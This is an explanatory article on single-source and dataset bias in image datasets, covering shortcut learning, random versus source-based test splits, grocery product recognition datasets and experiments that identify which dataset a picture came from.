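# Single-source bias in image datasets: how the place and manner of photography shape what vision models learn about object categories

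## How the place where photographs are taken enters what a model learns

Single-source bias is a distortion that arises in an image dataset, and in any model trained on it, when the pictures of a category come from one source or very few. A source can be a place, a camera, a photographic session or a way of collecting pictures. The setting of a picture is everything in it except the object, including background, lighting, blur, framing, resolution and faint traces of the camera. When all the training pictures of a product come from one shop, a model may learn to identify the product by its own features or by those of the shop.

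An image classifier is a program that assigns a category to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic with adjustable coefficients. Developers supply a training set of pictures labelled with the right category, and an optimisation procedure gradually changes the coefficients to reduce the errors. The network comes to compute features, such as the strength of an edge or the amount of green in a region, which later layers combine into a score for each category. The label "cow" applies to the whole picture and does not mark which pixels show the cow and which show the grass, so a feature of the grass is as useful as a feature of the animal if it reduces the errors by as much.

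Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures kept out of training. They usually make this set with a random split, shuffling the whole collection and setting some of it aside, so the training and test sets contain pictures from the same sources. A split by source instead puts all the pictures from each source in either the training set or the test set.

### How a collection becomes lopsided

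*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) lists several ways a dataset can misrepresent the visual world. One of these, capture bias, comes from how people take pictures, including the device, the light, the viewpoint and the photographer's habits. The paper's example is an image search for "mug", which returned mugs with the handle almost always on the right. Cutting away the background would not remove this bias, because the handle is part of the mug.

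Selection bias comes from which objects or scenes a dataset includes. Most of the photographs in ImageNet, a large and widely used training set, date from before 2009, so the phones in them are from that time. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) gives this as the reason most of the classifiers tested did poorly at recognizing modern phones.

A dataset has negative set bias when its images without the category poorly represent what lies outside that category. Torralba and Efros asked how a classifier could learn to find the boat and ignore the water under it when every boat picture has water in it. The training set also needs pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, which someone who collects only boat pictures will not have.

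*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) points out that pictures from a single session can share small effects of lighting or camera temperature that a person would hardly notice but a network may still pick up.

### One setting for all categories, or one for each

Two quite different situations go under the name of single-source bias.

Suppose a shopkeeper photographs all her products on the same shelf under the same lamp. A classifier gains nothing by using the shelf, which gives no clue whether a tin holds soup or beans. But every training image of soup was taken from the same distance and in the same light, so training never penalised features that work only under those conditions. Early collections of supermarket photographs came close to this.

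*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which each category has its own setting, with cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. A network can do well on such pictures by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and then fail on a cow at the beach. The best-known illustration, a story about a network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned the time of day instead, probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which investigated the story's origins. Real collections can mix shared and category-specific settings. PlantVillage, a set of leaf photographs on plain backgrounds, seems to have a shared setting but was found to contain clues to the label as well.

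Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave the distinction a formal version. Let p describe the training pictures and q the pictures that the model meets later, and let z stand for features that do not determine the label y, such as the background. Diversity shift measures how much probability lies on values of z that occur on one side only (the set S). Correlation shift looks at the values that occur on both sides (the set T) and measures how far their link to the label has changed:

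$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If the shopkeeper's model is used in kitchens that look nothing like her shelf, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Bayes' rule to make a similar division. They wrote the probability of a label, given an image, as the product of terms for the object, the setting and how common the label is. The setting term is the setting's frequency among objects with that label, divided by its frequency regardless of label. It equals 1 and has no effect when objects with different labels share the same setting, but it can outweigh the other terms when their settings differ. They considered generalising to settings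 absent from training the harder problem and the more common one in real data.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because most of the special training methods that Ye and colleagues tried beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

Camera settings offer a fairly clean way to study the effect of shared photographic conditions, since there is little reason for a given shutter speed to be used more for laptops than for cups. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera metadata in 13 well-known datasets, where it survives for about 3% of 1.3 billion images. The settings clustered around a few values, and photographers had used automatic settings for 50 to 80% of the pictures. They then photographed ten kinds of household and office object on a grey cloth in a blacked-out room, running one camera through its combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity.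 Only two of 23 classifiers did about as well on these simple pictures as on ImageNet, while the others lost between 10 and 50%.

Some of that loss may have nothing to do with exposure, because a table with five water bottles on it is not a typical ImageNet picture. Comparing the new pictures with each other gives better evidence, because the objects and the table stayed the same. Accuracy was highest for the pictures taken at normal exposure and fell as they got darker or brighter. Training on more images helped, and every model that averaged above 80% had trained on at least 400 million.

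### A worked example with separate settings

Suppose a classifier can use two cues to distinguish cows from camels, which are equally common. The animal's shape indicates the right category 90% of the time, and the background, grass or sand, does so 99% of the time. Given the category, the two cues are independent, so a mistake in one does not change the chance of a mistake in the other.

Under these assumptions, each cue contributes its log-odds, the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, and the contributions add. Shape contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9, about 2.2. Background contributes ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99, about 4.6. When the cues conflict, the background outweighs shape by 2.4, which corresponds to odds of 11 to 1. The best possible classifier for these data therefore always follows the background, and shape affects only its confidence.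 Adding a second independent shape cue, as good as the first, would not change this, since 2.2 + 2.2 is still less than 4.6.

Next, move both animals to a place where background and category are unrelated.

| The classifier uses | Random split | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues, weighted optimally for the training data | 99% | 50% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |

Guessing without looking at the picture would give 50% accuracy here. On the random split, the classifier that does worse in the new place scores nine points higher than the other. The confidence scores are misleading too. In the new place, the cues conflict in half of all pictures, and on those the classifier that relies on the background gives its answer a probability of about 92% but is right one time in ten.

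In the training data, the background carries 0.92 bits of information about the label and shape carries 0.53, where 1 bit is enough to decide between two equally common categories. If the cows and camels had all stood on the same sand, the background would have carried 0 bits. On the scale of Ye and colleagues, the move to the new place is a correlation shift of 0.49. There is no diversity shift, because grass and sand both occur there too. A real move would usually also bring some unfamiliar backgrounds.

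Arjovsky and colleagues used handwritten digits to build Colored MNIST, a dataset with much the same structure. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in the training data, but the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. A real network may not necessarily weigh its cues as the ideal classifier does, and from about 2018 researchers ran experiments on trained networks to measure how much they rely on the background.

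### Why a random split does not reveal the fault

The 99% in the table correctly measures accuracy on more pictures from the same sources, but it cannot show which rule produced that accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position, and any of these rules would pass a test on similar pictures. The small network that the researchers trained had learned position. When they moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. A rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when the setting changes is called a shortcut.

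Arjovsky and colleagues partly blame shuffling, which is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". If 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures discards that evidence.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a project on recognising British wildlife, notes that an animal passing a fixed camera usually triggers a burst of nearly identical frames, and that the camera records the same background for months or years. A random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the test score even where the background gives no hint of the species.

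Random splits overstate a model's accuracy in new places by amounts that vary a good deal. For recognising tree species from laser scans, *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.936 on a random split and 0.815 when the test forests are absent from training, a drop of 12.1 points (95% interval 7.0 to 18.4). Some of the drop may not come from reliance on the setting, because removing a forest also removes training examples of its species. The drop tended to be larger where fewer examples remained.

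*Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) is at the other extreme. Over 30 runs, the average AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 when each scene was kept entirely on one side of the split. Random splitting did little harm for this task, but only the comparison could show that.

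The comparison is impossible when all the pictures of a category come from one source, because holding that source out leaves no examples of the category to learn from. In one of the crop disease collections in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026), 4 of the 25 classes have photos from only one date, so no split by date can put every class in both the training and test sets.

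Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that a test score estimates accuracy in the world only if the test pictures are a random sample of what the model will meet, and that dataset builders almost never draw such a sample. Every X-ray from one hospital over a year might qualify, but only for that hospital. They conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation and that researchers should examine how a model reaches its decisions. They are right to warn against reading test scores as guarantees, but giving up on held-out pictures seems to go too far, because a test in even one new place would have distinguished the 50% classifier from the 90% one.

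### When the setting is fair evidence

Boats are usually on water, so a classifier can reasonably count water as evidence for "boat". People also use context. They recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, and can sometimes recognise objects in their scene that are too degraded to identify alone, according to *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) notes that the early experiments on this, which used line drawings, proved hard to replicate.

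The statistical definition of a spurious correlation, one that is not causal, is of limited use here because a correlation can be predictive without being causal. Moonlight does not cause the tides, but the brightness of the night predicts them well enough because the moon affects both. The example comes from Bell and Wang (2024), who examined how 287 papers decide that a correlation is spurious in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Only 12 papers relied on causation. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, followed by irrelevance to the task in 104. Others objected that the correlation does harm, or that a human would not use it. Bell and Wang also noticed that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean.

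That omission causes most of the problem with photographs, because whether water is good evidence for a boat depends on where the model will work. Water helps in sorting holiday pictures. It doesn't help with a camera fixed on a harbour, where every frame contains water, and it misleads in a yard where boats stand on trailers. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) treats such cues as unstable but potentially useful, because they can raise accuracy if their link to the label is relearned for the new place. The classifier that followed the background in the worked example would be the right choice anywhere that cows were on grass and camels on sand 99% of the time. The mistake is using its background weight of 4.6 in a place where that weight should be zero.

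*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) instead counts a cue from the setting as harmful if it can trigger the label when the labelled object is absent. A bird feeder may reasonably make "hummingbird" more likely, but the classifier in that work also labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". By this standard, the cow and camel classifier is at fault even in the place where its training photographs were taken. Its training set had no empty meadows, and it would label one "cow" with a probability of 99% from the background cue alone.

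## Grocery photographs, from one shop to many (2007 onwards)

Supermarkets sell thousands of products, many nearly alike, and keep changing their stock and packaging, so nobody can photograph every product in every shop. Developers therefore tend to train models on existing pictures, often studio photographs from a retailer's website, but want the models to recognise products on crowded shelves.

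In *Recognizing Groceries in situ Using in vitro Training Data*, Merler, Galleguillos and Belongie (2007) built a dataset called GroZi-120 to study this problem. The intended use was a portable device that would help blind people find the items on a shopping list. They searched the web for pictures matching a list of about 4,000 barcodes from a campus convenience store, and chose 120 products that were easy to find online. This produced 676 training pictures, between 2 and 14 for each product, from which they removed the backgrounds. For testing, they filmed 29 videos in the store on one day with one camcorder, then cut the products out of every fifth frame, which produced 11,194 cut-outs from half an hour of film.

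### Cut-outs and whole shelves

They tried three common methods of the time, none of which used a neural network.

Colour histogram matching ignores shape. It sorts a picture's pixels into 32 bins by colour, leaving out brightness, and averages the counts over a product's web pictures to make a template. The more a cut-out's counts overlap with the template, the better the match.

SIFT picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of printed letters, and describes the pattern of light and dark around each one in a form that changes little when the object turns or appears at a different size. The score is the number of points that match.

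The remaining method measures differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. The AdaBoost algorithm selects the most useful of these measurements and arranges them in up to 14 stages, each of which can reject a candidate. The method needs many examples, so Merler and colleagues added distorted copies of the web pictures until they had 200 per product.

On the cut-outs, SIFT did best overall and AdaBoost worst. Colour matching failed on a mostly white box that SIFT recognised by its lettering, but succeeded on a yellow, orange and green product with few distinctive details. Merler and colleagues used only the ten cut-outs per product with the most SIFT points, because those tended to be less blurred. This made the test easier than one using all 11,194 cut-outs, and probably also favoured SIFT over the other methods.

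All three methods did poorly at finding products in whole video frames. SIFT was again the best, but when a frame contained the product, the centre of SIFT's detection fell on it only 22% of the time on average. On frames that showed none of the 120 products, its false-positive rate was 62%. The published table gives identical averages for colour matching and AdaBoost, but the text ranks colour matching higher, so one of those two rows is probably a misprint.

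Cutting out the products had removed most of the difficulty. In a whole frame, neighbouring packages also carry letters and bright colours, some of which resemble parts of the product. Colour matching worked well for one orange product because nothing around it was orange, but SIFT matched the text on its neighbours. The web pictures had no shelves, so the colour and SIFT templates held no information about what usually surrounds a product, which is a form of negative set bias.

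The GroZi-120 test footage came from one shop, filmed on one day with one camcorder, so the results do not show how much accuracy would vary between shops. Training used no pictures from that shop, so familiarity with it could not inflate the scores, and in that respect GroZi-120 was stricter than many later datasets. The test cut-outs are also highly repetitive. They come from every fifth frame of video shot at 30 frames a second, or six frames per second, so the average product's 93 cut-outs could come from about 16 seconds of video. The 11,194 cut-outs are therefore much less useful for estimating accuracy elsewhere than the same number of separate photographs would be.

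### Studio pictures, kitchen cupboards and checkout counters

George, Mircic and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-Grained Product Class Recognition for Assisted Shopping*, wanted to train a system once and use it in many shops. They used Grocery Products, a dataset that by their count has 3,235 training pictures from the web and 680 smartphone photographs of shelves in real shops. Each product had only one training picture, so a model could not compare views of the same packet to learn which of its properties change with light or angle. An earlier attempt to identify the exact products had reached a mean average precision (a ranking score out of 100%) of about 23.5%.

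The 2015 system had the easier task of naming one of 26 classes, such as coffee or rice. It searched the training pictures for patches that were frequent in one class and rare in the others, and kept 210 patch detectors per class. This rule excludes a logo that a brand prints on several kinds of product, but keeps the cup that appears on many coffee packets. Small patches can also remain visible when another product hides half the packet. However, the system could only check that a patch was rare among other studio pictures, which did not include price tags or shelf edges.

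Jund, Abdo and colleagues (2016), in *The Freiburg Groceries Dataset*, instead collected training pictures in various shops, flats and offices in one German city. They used four smartphones to take 4,947 pictures of 25 broad classes of groceries. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on these pictures averaged 78.9% accuracy.

They had divided the pictures into five equal parts, spread each class evenly over the parts, and used each part once as the test set. Nothing kept pictures from the same shop in the same part, so the 78.9% is best read as accuracy on pictures from shops that also appear in the training set. The standard deviation over the five rounds was only 0.5 points, so the result hardly depended on how the pictures were divided. That figure does not measure how accuracy would vary from shop to shop.

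The mistakes suggest that the network relied at least partly on the products. It often labelled plain white packages "flour", and it mistook cereal boxes with fruit on the front for juice. Jund and colleagues also built 37 cluttered scenes in their laboratory, which could have been used to test the network in a new place. But they tried it only on hand-selected patches and gave examples instead of an accuracy figure.

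In *RPC*, Wei, Cui and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the training and test pictures very different. For training, they put each of 200 products on a turntable and photographed it from four heights at every 9 degrees of rotation. For testing, they scattered products over a white board, about 12 at a time on average, and took 30,000 pictures from above. They wanted a shop to be able to add each new product to the checkout system by photographing it once, without collecting pictures of it among other products.

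A detector, a network that draws a box around each object and names it, learned from four versions of the training pictures. A test picture counts as correct only if the detector lists every product and the correct number of each.

| Training pictures | Checkouts entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Single products on the turntable | 0.01% |
| Products cut out and pasted together | 9.27% |
| Pasted pictures with altered light and shadows | 45.60% |
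| Both kinds of pasted picture | 56.68% |

The measure is strict. A system that got each of 12 items right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 54% of the lists. Pasting products together fixed the most obvious mismatch, between images of one object and images of many, but still left more than 90% of checkouts wrong. Changing the look of the same kind of pasted picture added 36 points. This is strong evidence of capture bias, because the products and the way of arranging them stayed the same.

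Wei and colleagues changed the look with CycleGAN, a network that learns to give pictures from one collection the appearance of another. The training pictures therefore took on the light and shadows of the board used for testing. Combining altered and unaltered pasted pictures raised accuracy further, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. Accuracy was 55.26% with 50,000 of each kind, almost ten points higher than with 100,000 altered ones.

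Later that year Li, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Data Priming Network for Automatic Check-Out*, raised the result to 80.51%. They dropped unrealistic views, such as a bag of crisps standing on its edge, by discarding any view in which the product covered less than 45% of the area it covered in its largest view. They also trained the network on its own labels for some of the test pictures, choosing those where its estimate of the number of items matched its number of confident detections. This is a sensible way to adapt a system to one counter, but the 80.51% applies to a board and camera whose pictures the network had already trained on, and a shop with a different counter would have to repeat the procedure.

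### The split in the Grocery Store dataset

Klasson, Zhang and Kjellström (2019), in *A Hierarchical Grocery Store Image Dataset with Visual and Semantic Labels*, took the shop into account when dividing their pictures. The Grocery Store dataset has 5,125 photographs of fruit, vegetables and refrigerated products in 81 classes, from 18 shops. They took them all with the same model of Android phone, at different distances and angles, and left in the clutter and misplaced items that a blind shopper's phone would also record.

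They noticed that pictures from one visit to a shop have similar light and backgrounds. To keep this from helping the model, they put all pictures of a given class from a given shop on the same side of the split. If a picture of Royal Gala apples from one shop is in the test set, none of that shop's Royal Gala pictures are in the training set, but its milk carton pictures may be. The table shows what the training set may contain when the test picture shows Royal Gala apples in shop A.

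| Possible training pictures | Random split | Split by class and shop | Split by shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Gala in shop A | yes | no | no |
| Other products in shop A | yes | yes | no |
| Royal Gala in other shops | yes | yes | yes |

The rule prevents the most direct kind of leak, in which a model recognises the same apples in the same bin under the same lamp. It does not make the test shop unfamiliar, because the model may have learned from other products how shop A's lighting changes colours. All the pictures were taken with the same camera, so no split of them could reveal whether the model depends on it.

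The rule also has a side effect in the opposite direction. Suppose two shops both sell apples, pears, milk and juice, with equal numbers of pictures. The training set contains the apples and pears from shop A and the milk and juice from shop B, and the test set contains the rest. A classifier that can recognise only the shop gets 50% of the training pictures right, because knowing the shop narrows four products down to two. It gets 0% of the test pictures right, because it predicts apples or pears for shop A, where the test pictures show only milk and juice. In a third shop it would have to guess, and would score 25%.

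In this example, the split created a connection between shops and products where there had been none. The effect should be much weaker with 18 shops and 81 classes, but it means the test score could be below the accuracy in a new shop as well as above it.

The scores were fairly high for 81 classes, the largest of which makes up less than 3% of the pictures. The best network, DenseNet-169, reached 84.0% accuracy after further training on the grocery pictures. A simpler classifier reached 85.0% using the retrained network's features, compared with 72.5% using the features the network had learned from ImageNet alone. Klasson and colleagues did not report an accuracy for a random split, so the benefit of their rule remains unmeasured.

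This separation between training and test photographs is also easy to lose. *Real-time Food Recipe Generation with Mobile Deep Learning and Large Language Model* (2026) describes merging the Grocery Store dataset with pictures from Google and with Fruits-360, a large set of fruit and vegetable pictures, and then splitting about 42,000 images 70:15:15. If the split was random, photographs of the same apples in the same bin could again end up in both the training and test sets. Merging adds another problem because the Fruits-360 pictures have white backgrounds and none of them show milk cartons, so in the combined collection a white background is a clue that the picture shows a fruit or vegetable.

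### How much accuracy falls in another shop

A direct measurement would require training the same model on the same number of pictures and comparing a random split with a split by shop. None of the grocery studies described here did this. In *Scoring, Not Learning*, Leis and Ma (2026) made a related measurement for duplicates, using a web collection of cheese pictures. A random split by file name left 60.5% of the test pictures with an identical copy in the training set, and a network scored 43.8% on those pictures and 28.7% on the rest.

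Some of this 15-point difference may arise because pictures that many websites copy are typical views and easier to recognise. But when Leis and Ma grouped the copies and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, accuracy on the new test set was 26.3%, close to the figure for pictures without a copy. Memorised copies therefore seem to account for much of the higher score. Web duplicates are an extreme case, and two photographs of the same fruit bin would presumably help a model less.

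The nearest thing to a comparison between shops is for detection, where the model has to find and outline products without naming them. *Unitail* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained ten detectors on shelf photographs and tested each on 2,940 pictures meant to match the training set in shop, camera and viewpoint, and on 500 from different shops. It scored the detectors by mean average precision, which here rewards finding more products, making fewer false detections and drawing more accurate outlines.

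All ten did worse in the other shops, by 6.2 to 11.8 points. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 57.3 to 48.0. Chen and colleagues' own detector lost the least, with its larger version falling from 60.3 to 54.1. The new pictures also came from several kinds of camera, were taken at new angles, and included unfamiliar products. They showed about 74 products each, compared with 147 in pictures from the familiar shops, so the framing must have been quite different. The loss of 6 to 12 points is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of all these changes, and accuracy at naming products could fall by more or less than accuracy at finding them.

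Visiting more shops does not by itself separate a product from its setting. Sheshappanavar, Anvekar and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Grocery Dataset of Realworld Point Clouds From Single View*, spent four months photographing 100 classes in 18 shops with phones that also record depth. Some shops kept milk and eggs in open racks and others behind refrigerator doors, and the dataset gives each placement its own class. Because the carton may be identical, a model has to use the setting to tell "milk" from "milk in cooler". The researchers also threw out shaky and blurred pictures, which a shopper's phone would produce.

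By 2026 much of the work had moved away from training a classifier on a fixed list of products. In *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, Maminta and Atienza (2026) tested 190 models that had learned from captioned web pictures to judge how well a picture fits a text. They did not train the models on the grocery pictures. For each picture, a model ranked written descriptions of 409 products. The best model ranked the right description first for 77.0% of the pictures and in its top five for 94.5%.

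These models had not been fitted to the dataset, so they could not have learned shortcuts from its shelves or cameras. The remaining errors were mostly confusions between similar products, as one would expect if the obstacle is the packaging rather than the shop. However, the test used only front-facing views, so it avoided one of the main difficulties of real shelves. The choice of web data also made a large difference, as one network design scored 60.8% with filtered web data and 44.3% with an earlier web collection.

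Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin (2026), in *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, returned to the problem of GroZi-120 with the resources of Walmart. Their encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, compares a product cut out of a shelf photograph with pictures in the company's catalogue and chooses the nearest one. A new product then needs only a catalogue picture and no retraining. For training they used 196,531 pictures of products in shops and the loss

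$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ \|f(q)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(q)-f(n)\|^2+\alpha\bigr)$$

Here f is the encoder, q the shop picture, p a catalogue picture of the same product and n one of a different product. The loss reaches zero once the right product is closer than the wrong one by at least the margin α. In the later stages of training, the wrong product was one of the 50 that looked most similar, and p was the catalogue picture that best matched the view in the shop. With wrong products drawn at random, accuracy was 73.8% instead of 80.7%.

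The same encoder without this training scored 53.8%, and Google's commercial Gemini-Embedding-2 scored 68.7%. When Zhang and colleagues removed every test product from the training set, accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 80.2%. Blur, glare and awkward angles affect most products in similar ways, so a model can learn to handle them on some products and apply what it learned to others. Merler and colleagues could not take advantage of this because their training set had no shop pictures of any product.

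That makes a single catalogue photograph much less of a handicap than it was in 2007, but the encoder chose among only 2,155 products, whereas a large supermarket chain may stock millions. Accuracy also ranged from 98% for frozen meals to 52% for motor oil. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the shops used for training from those used for testing, so the half-point loss applies to new products in shops that may also appear in the training data.

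## Telling image datasets apart (2011 onwards)

Like the grocery researchers, people working on object recognition mostly trained and tested within a single collection. In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006), Ponce, Berg and colleagues warned that the datasets of the time had a rather limited range of variation. Five years later, Torralba and Efros could still find almost no papers in which researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. Researchers had built each new dataset partly to correct the faults of earlier ones, replacing professional stock photographs with pictures from Google, and single centred objects with cluttered scenes. Torralba and Efros suspected that much the same biases kept returning in other forms.

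### Guessing where a picture came from

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) begins with a game called Name That Dataset, in which players match pictures to the datasets they came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, nobody could do better than chance, which is about 8% with 12 datasets.

For a computer version, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 training pictures from each dataset and reduced each picture to a simple description, such as a tiny thumbnail or a count of common edge patterns. A linear classifier, which scores each dataset by adding up weighted features, then identified the source of 39% of new pictures using the best of four descriptions. Accuracy was still rising at the largest training size. People played an easier version, with three highly typical pictures from each dataset. Most players in the researchers' laboratories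 got more than 75% right, and the researchers report that the winner at a conference that year got all of them right.

Part of the 39% reflects the datasets' different aims. Some datasets consist of street scenes and others of single objects, and COIL-100 shows household objects on a black background. To remove the difference in subject, Torralba and Efros cut out the cars from five datasets and repeated the test on the cut-outs. The classifier still identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, against a chance level of 20%. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. These differences include both capture bias and selection bias.

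Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with features from a neural network trained on ImageNet. These features separated 12 datasets much better than older, hand-designed features did. They also did better when the researchers took equal numbers of pictures in the same 40 categories from each of four datasets, so the advantage did not depend on the datasets containing different kinds of object. Features that describe objects in more detail apparently also describe more of a dataset's distinctive characteristics.

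### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Classifiers can learn to identify which dataset an image came from, but this does not show that the bias does harm. To test for harm, Torralba and Efros trained one classifier on each of six datasets to identify pictures with cars, using the same number of examples from each, and tested every classifier on all six.

They scored the results by average precision (AP). The classifier ranks the test pictures by its estimate of how likely each is to contain a car. Precision at a given picture is the share of pictures up to and including it that have cars, and AP is the average of the precision values at the pictures that have cars. If there are three cars and they come first, third and sixth in the ranking, AP is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or about 72%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of test pictures with cars,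 about 5% in this test.

| Test dataset | AP when trained on the same dataset | Average AP when trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| PASCAL | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 39.4% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 34.1% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

Comparing results on the same test dataset, as the table does, is safer than following one classifier across datasets, because some datasets are much easier than others. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet but averaged 33.9% on the other datasets, because the test pictures in Caltech-101 and MSRC were very easy. The two averages in the bottom row give each test dataset equal weight, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall from 53.4% to 27.5%.

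Caltech-101 has the largest gap, and Torralba and Efros thought researchers should have retired it long before, as Ponce and colleagues had argued in 2006. But excluding it only changes the averages to 44.6% and 24.7%, nearly the same proportional loss. One encouraging result among the newer datasets was that a classifier trained on ImageNet did slightly better on PASCAL than one trained on PASCAL itself.

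These classifiers had only 500 pictures with cars to learn from, and they used hand-designed features, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current models. Some of the loss comes from what Torralba and Efros call label bias, where different people apply the same word differently. If one dataset's "cars" are mostly racing cars seen from behind, no method could learn from them that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

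### The rest of the world

To measure negative set bias, Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each dataset and tested it twice, both times on cars from that dataset. The negatives (image regions without a car) came from the same dataset in the first test and from all six datasets in the second. Both tests used the same number of negatives.

AP fell from 67.6% to 53.8% for the SUN09 detector, and by 9 to 11 points for the LabelMe and PASCAL detectors. These detectors evidently classified some regions from other datasets as cars because they had never been trained to reject them. The ImageNet detector did not get worse, which Torralba and Efros attribute to its varied negatives. The Caltech-101 detector's AP did not change either, but probably because the cars in that dataset are so easy to find.

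The new negatives lowered AP by an average of 5.9 points across the six datasets. In the full test, where the cars also came from another dataset, AP for car detection fell by 27.6 points, from 72.4% to 44.8%. Negatives therefore seem to account for only about a fifth of the loss, although this is probably an underestimate because the pooled set still included some of each dataset's own negatives.

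The share can be much larger for other categories. Tommasi and colleagues used network features to train a cow classifier on the MSRCORID dataset. Its AP was 78% lower on other datasets than on MSRCORID, but only 41% lower when the test negatives also came from MSRCORID.

### What an example is worth elsewhere

A developer who needs more training pictures might borrow some from another dataset. Torralba and Efros measured how useful these would be by giving each example a "market value", α, defined by

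$$AP_{j\to j}(n)=AP_{i\to j}(n/\alpha)$$

The left side is the AP on test images from dataset j after training on n examples from dataset j. The right side is the AP on the same test images after training on n/α examples from dataset i. If α is 0.5, it takes twice as many examples from dataset i to reach the same AP.

On the PASCAL test, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, so about 4,800 LabelMe cars were equivalent to 1,250 PASCAL cars. Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest improvement on PASCAL, perhaps 10% in AP, would take ten times as much data, or nearly 50,000 LabelMe cars. The values were not symmetric. A SUN09 car was worth 0.91 LabelMe cars on the LabelMe test, but a LabelMe car was worth only 0.41 SUN09 cars on the SUN09 test. No car from another dataset was worth as much as one from the test's own dataset, although the definition allows this.

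The measure makes small losses of accuracy look large, because accuracy rises slowly with the amount of data. In these experiments, the logarithm of the error, 1 − AP, fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of n. If ten times as many examples reduce the error by 20%, and borrowed examples give an error 10% higher than the same number of native ones, α is only 0.37. α is a good guide to how much borrowed data a developer would need, but a poor guide to how badly a model trained on that data would perform.

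Tommasi and colleagues tested a method that other researchers had developed by 2015 to separate the weights common to all datasets from those specific to each. They found that it usually helped with the older features, but that pooling all the pictures worked better with neural network features.

### The game with web collections

The datasets of 2011 were small, and many people expected collecting millions of pictures from the web to reduce the bias. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this with three of the largest and most varied collections. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the wider web, and DataComp has about a billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

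A network trained on a million pictures from each of three collections classified new pictures by source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, with no time limit and as many labelled examples as they wanted. A network with 7,000 parameters, a few thousandths of one per cent of the number in large models, still reached 72.4%.

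Liu and He also tried three more collections, and accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible groups of three. It was lowest, at 62.8%, for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both take their pictures from Common Crawl and select them with CLIP, a model that judges how well a picture matches a caption, so how pictures are collected matters. When Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC, accuracy on new pictures was about 33%, no better than chance, so the network needs real differences between collections to succeed.

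A classifier can tell datasets apart even when the differences between them are very small. ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, was built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Liu and He's classifier still told the two apart with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

To see if the network was relying on invisible traces, such as those left by JPEG compression, they damaged both the training and test pictures. Accuracy was 75.1% with strong noise, 78.1% with strong blur, and 78.4% after reducing the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces. It had also learned something useful about objects, since its features gave 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a new final layer, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. But a standard method of learning without labels reached 76.7%.

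### Which cues give a collection away

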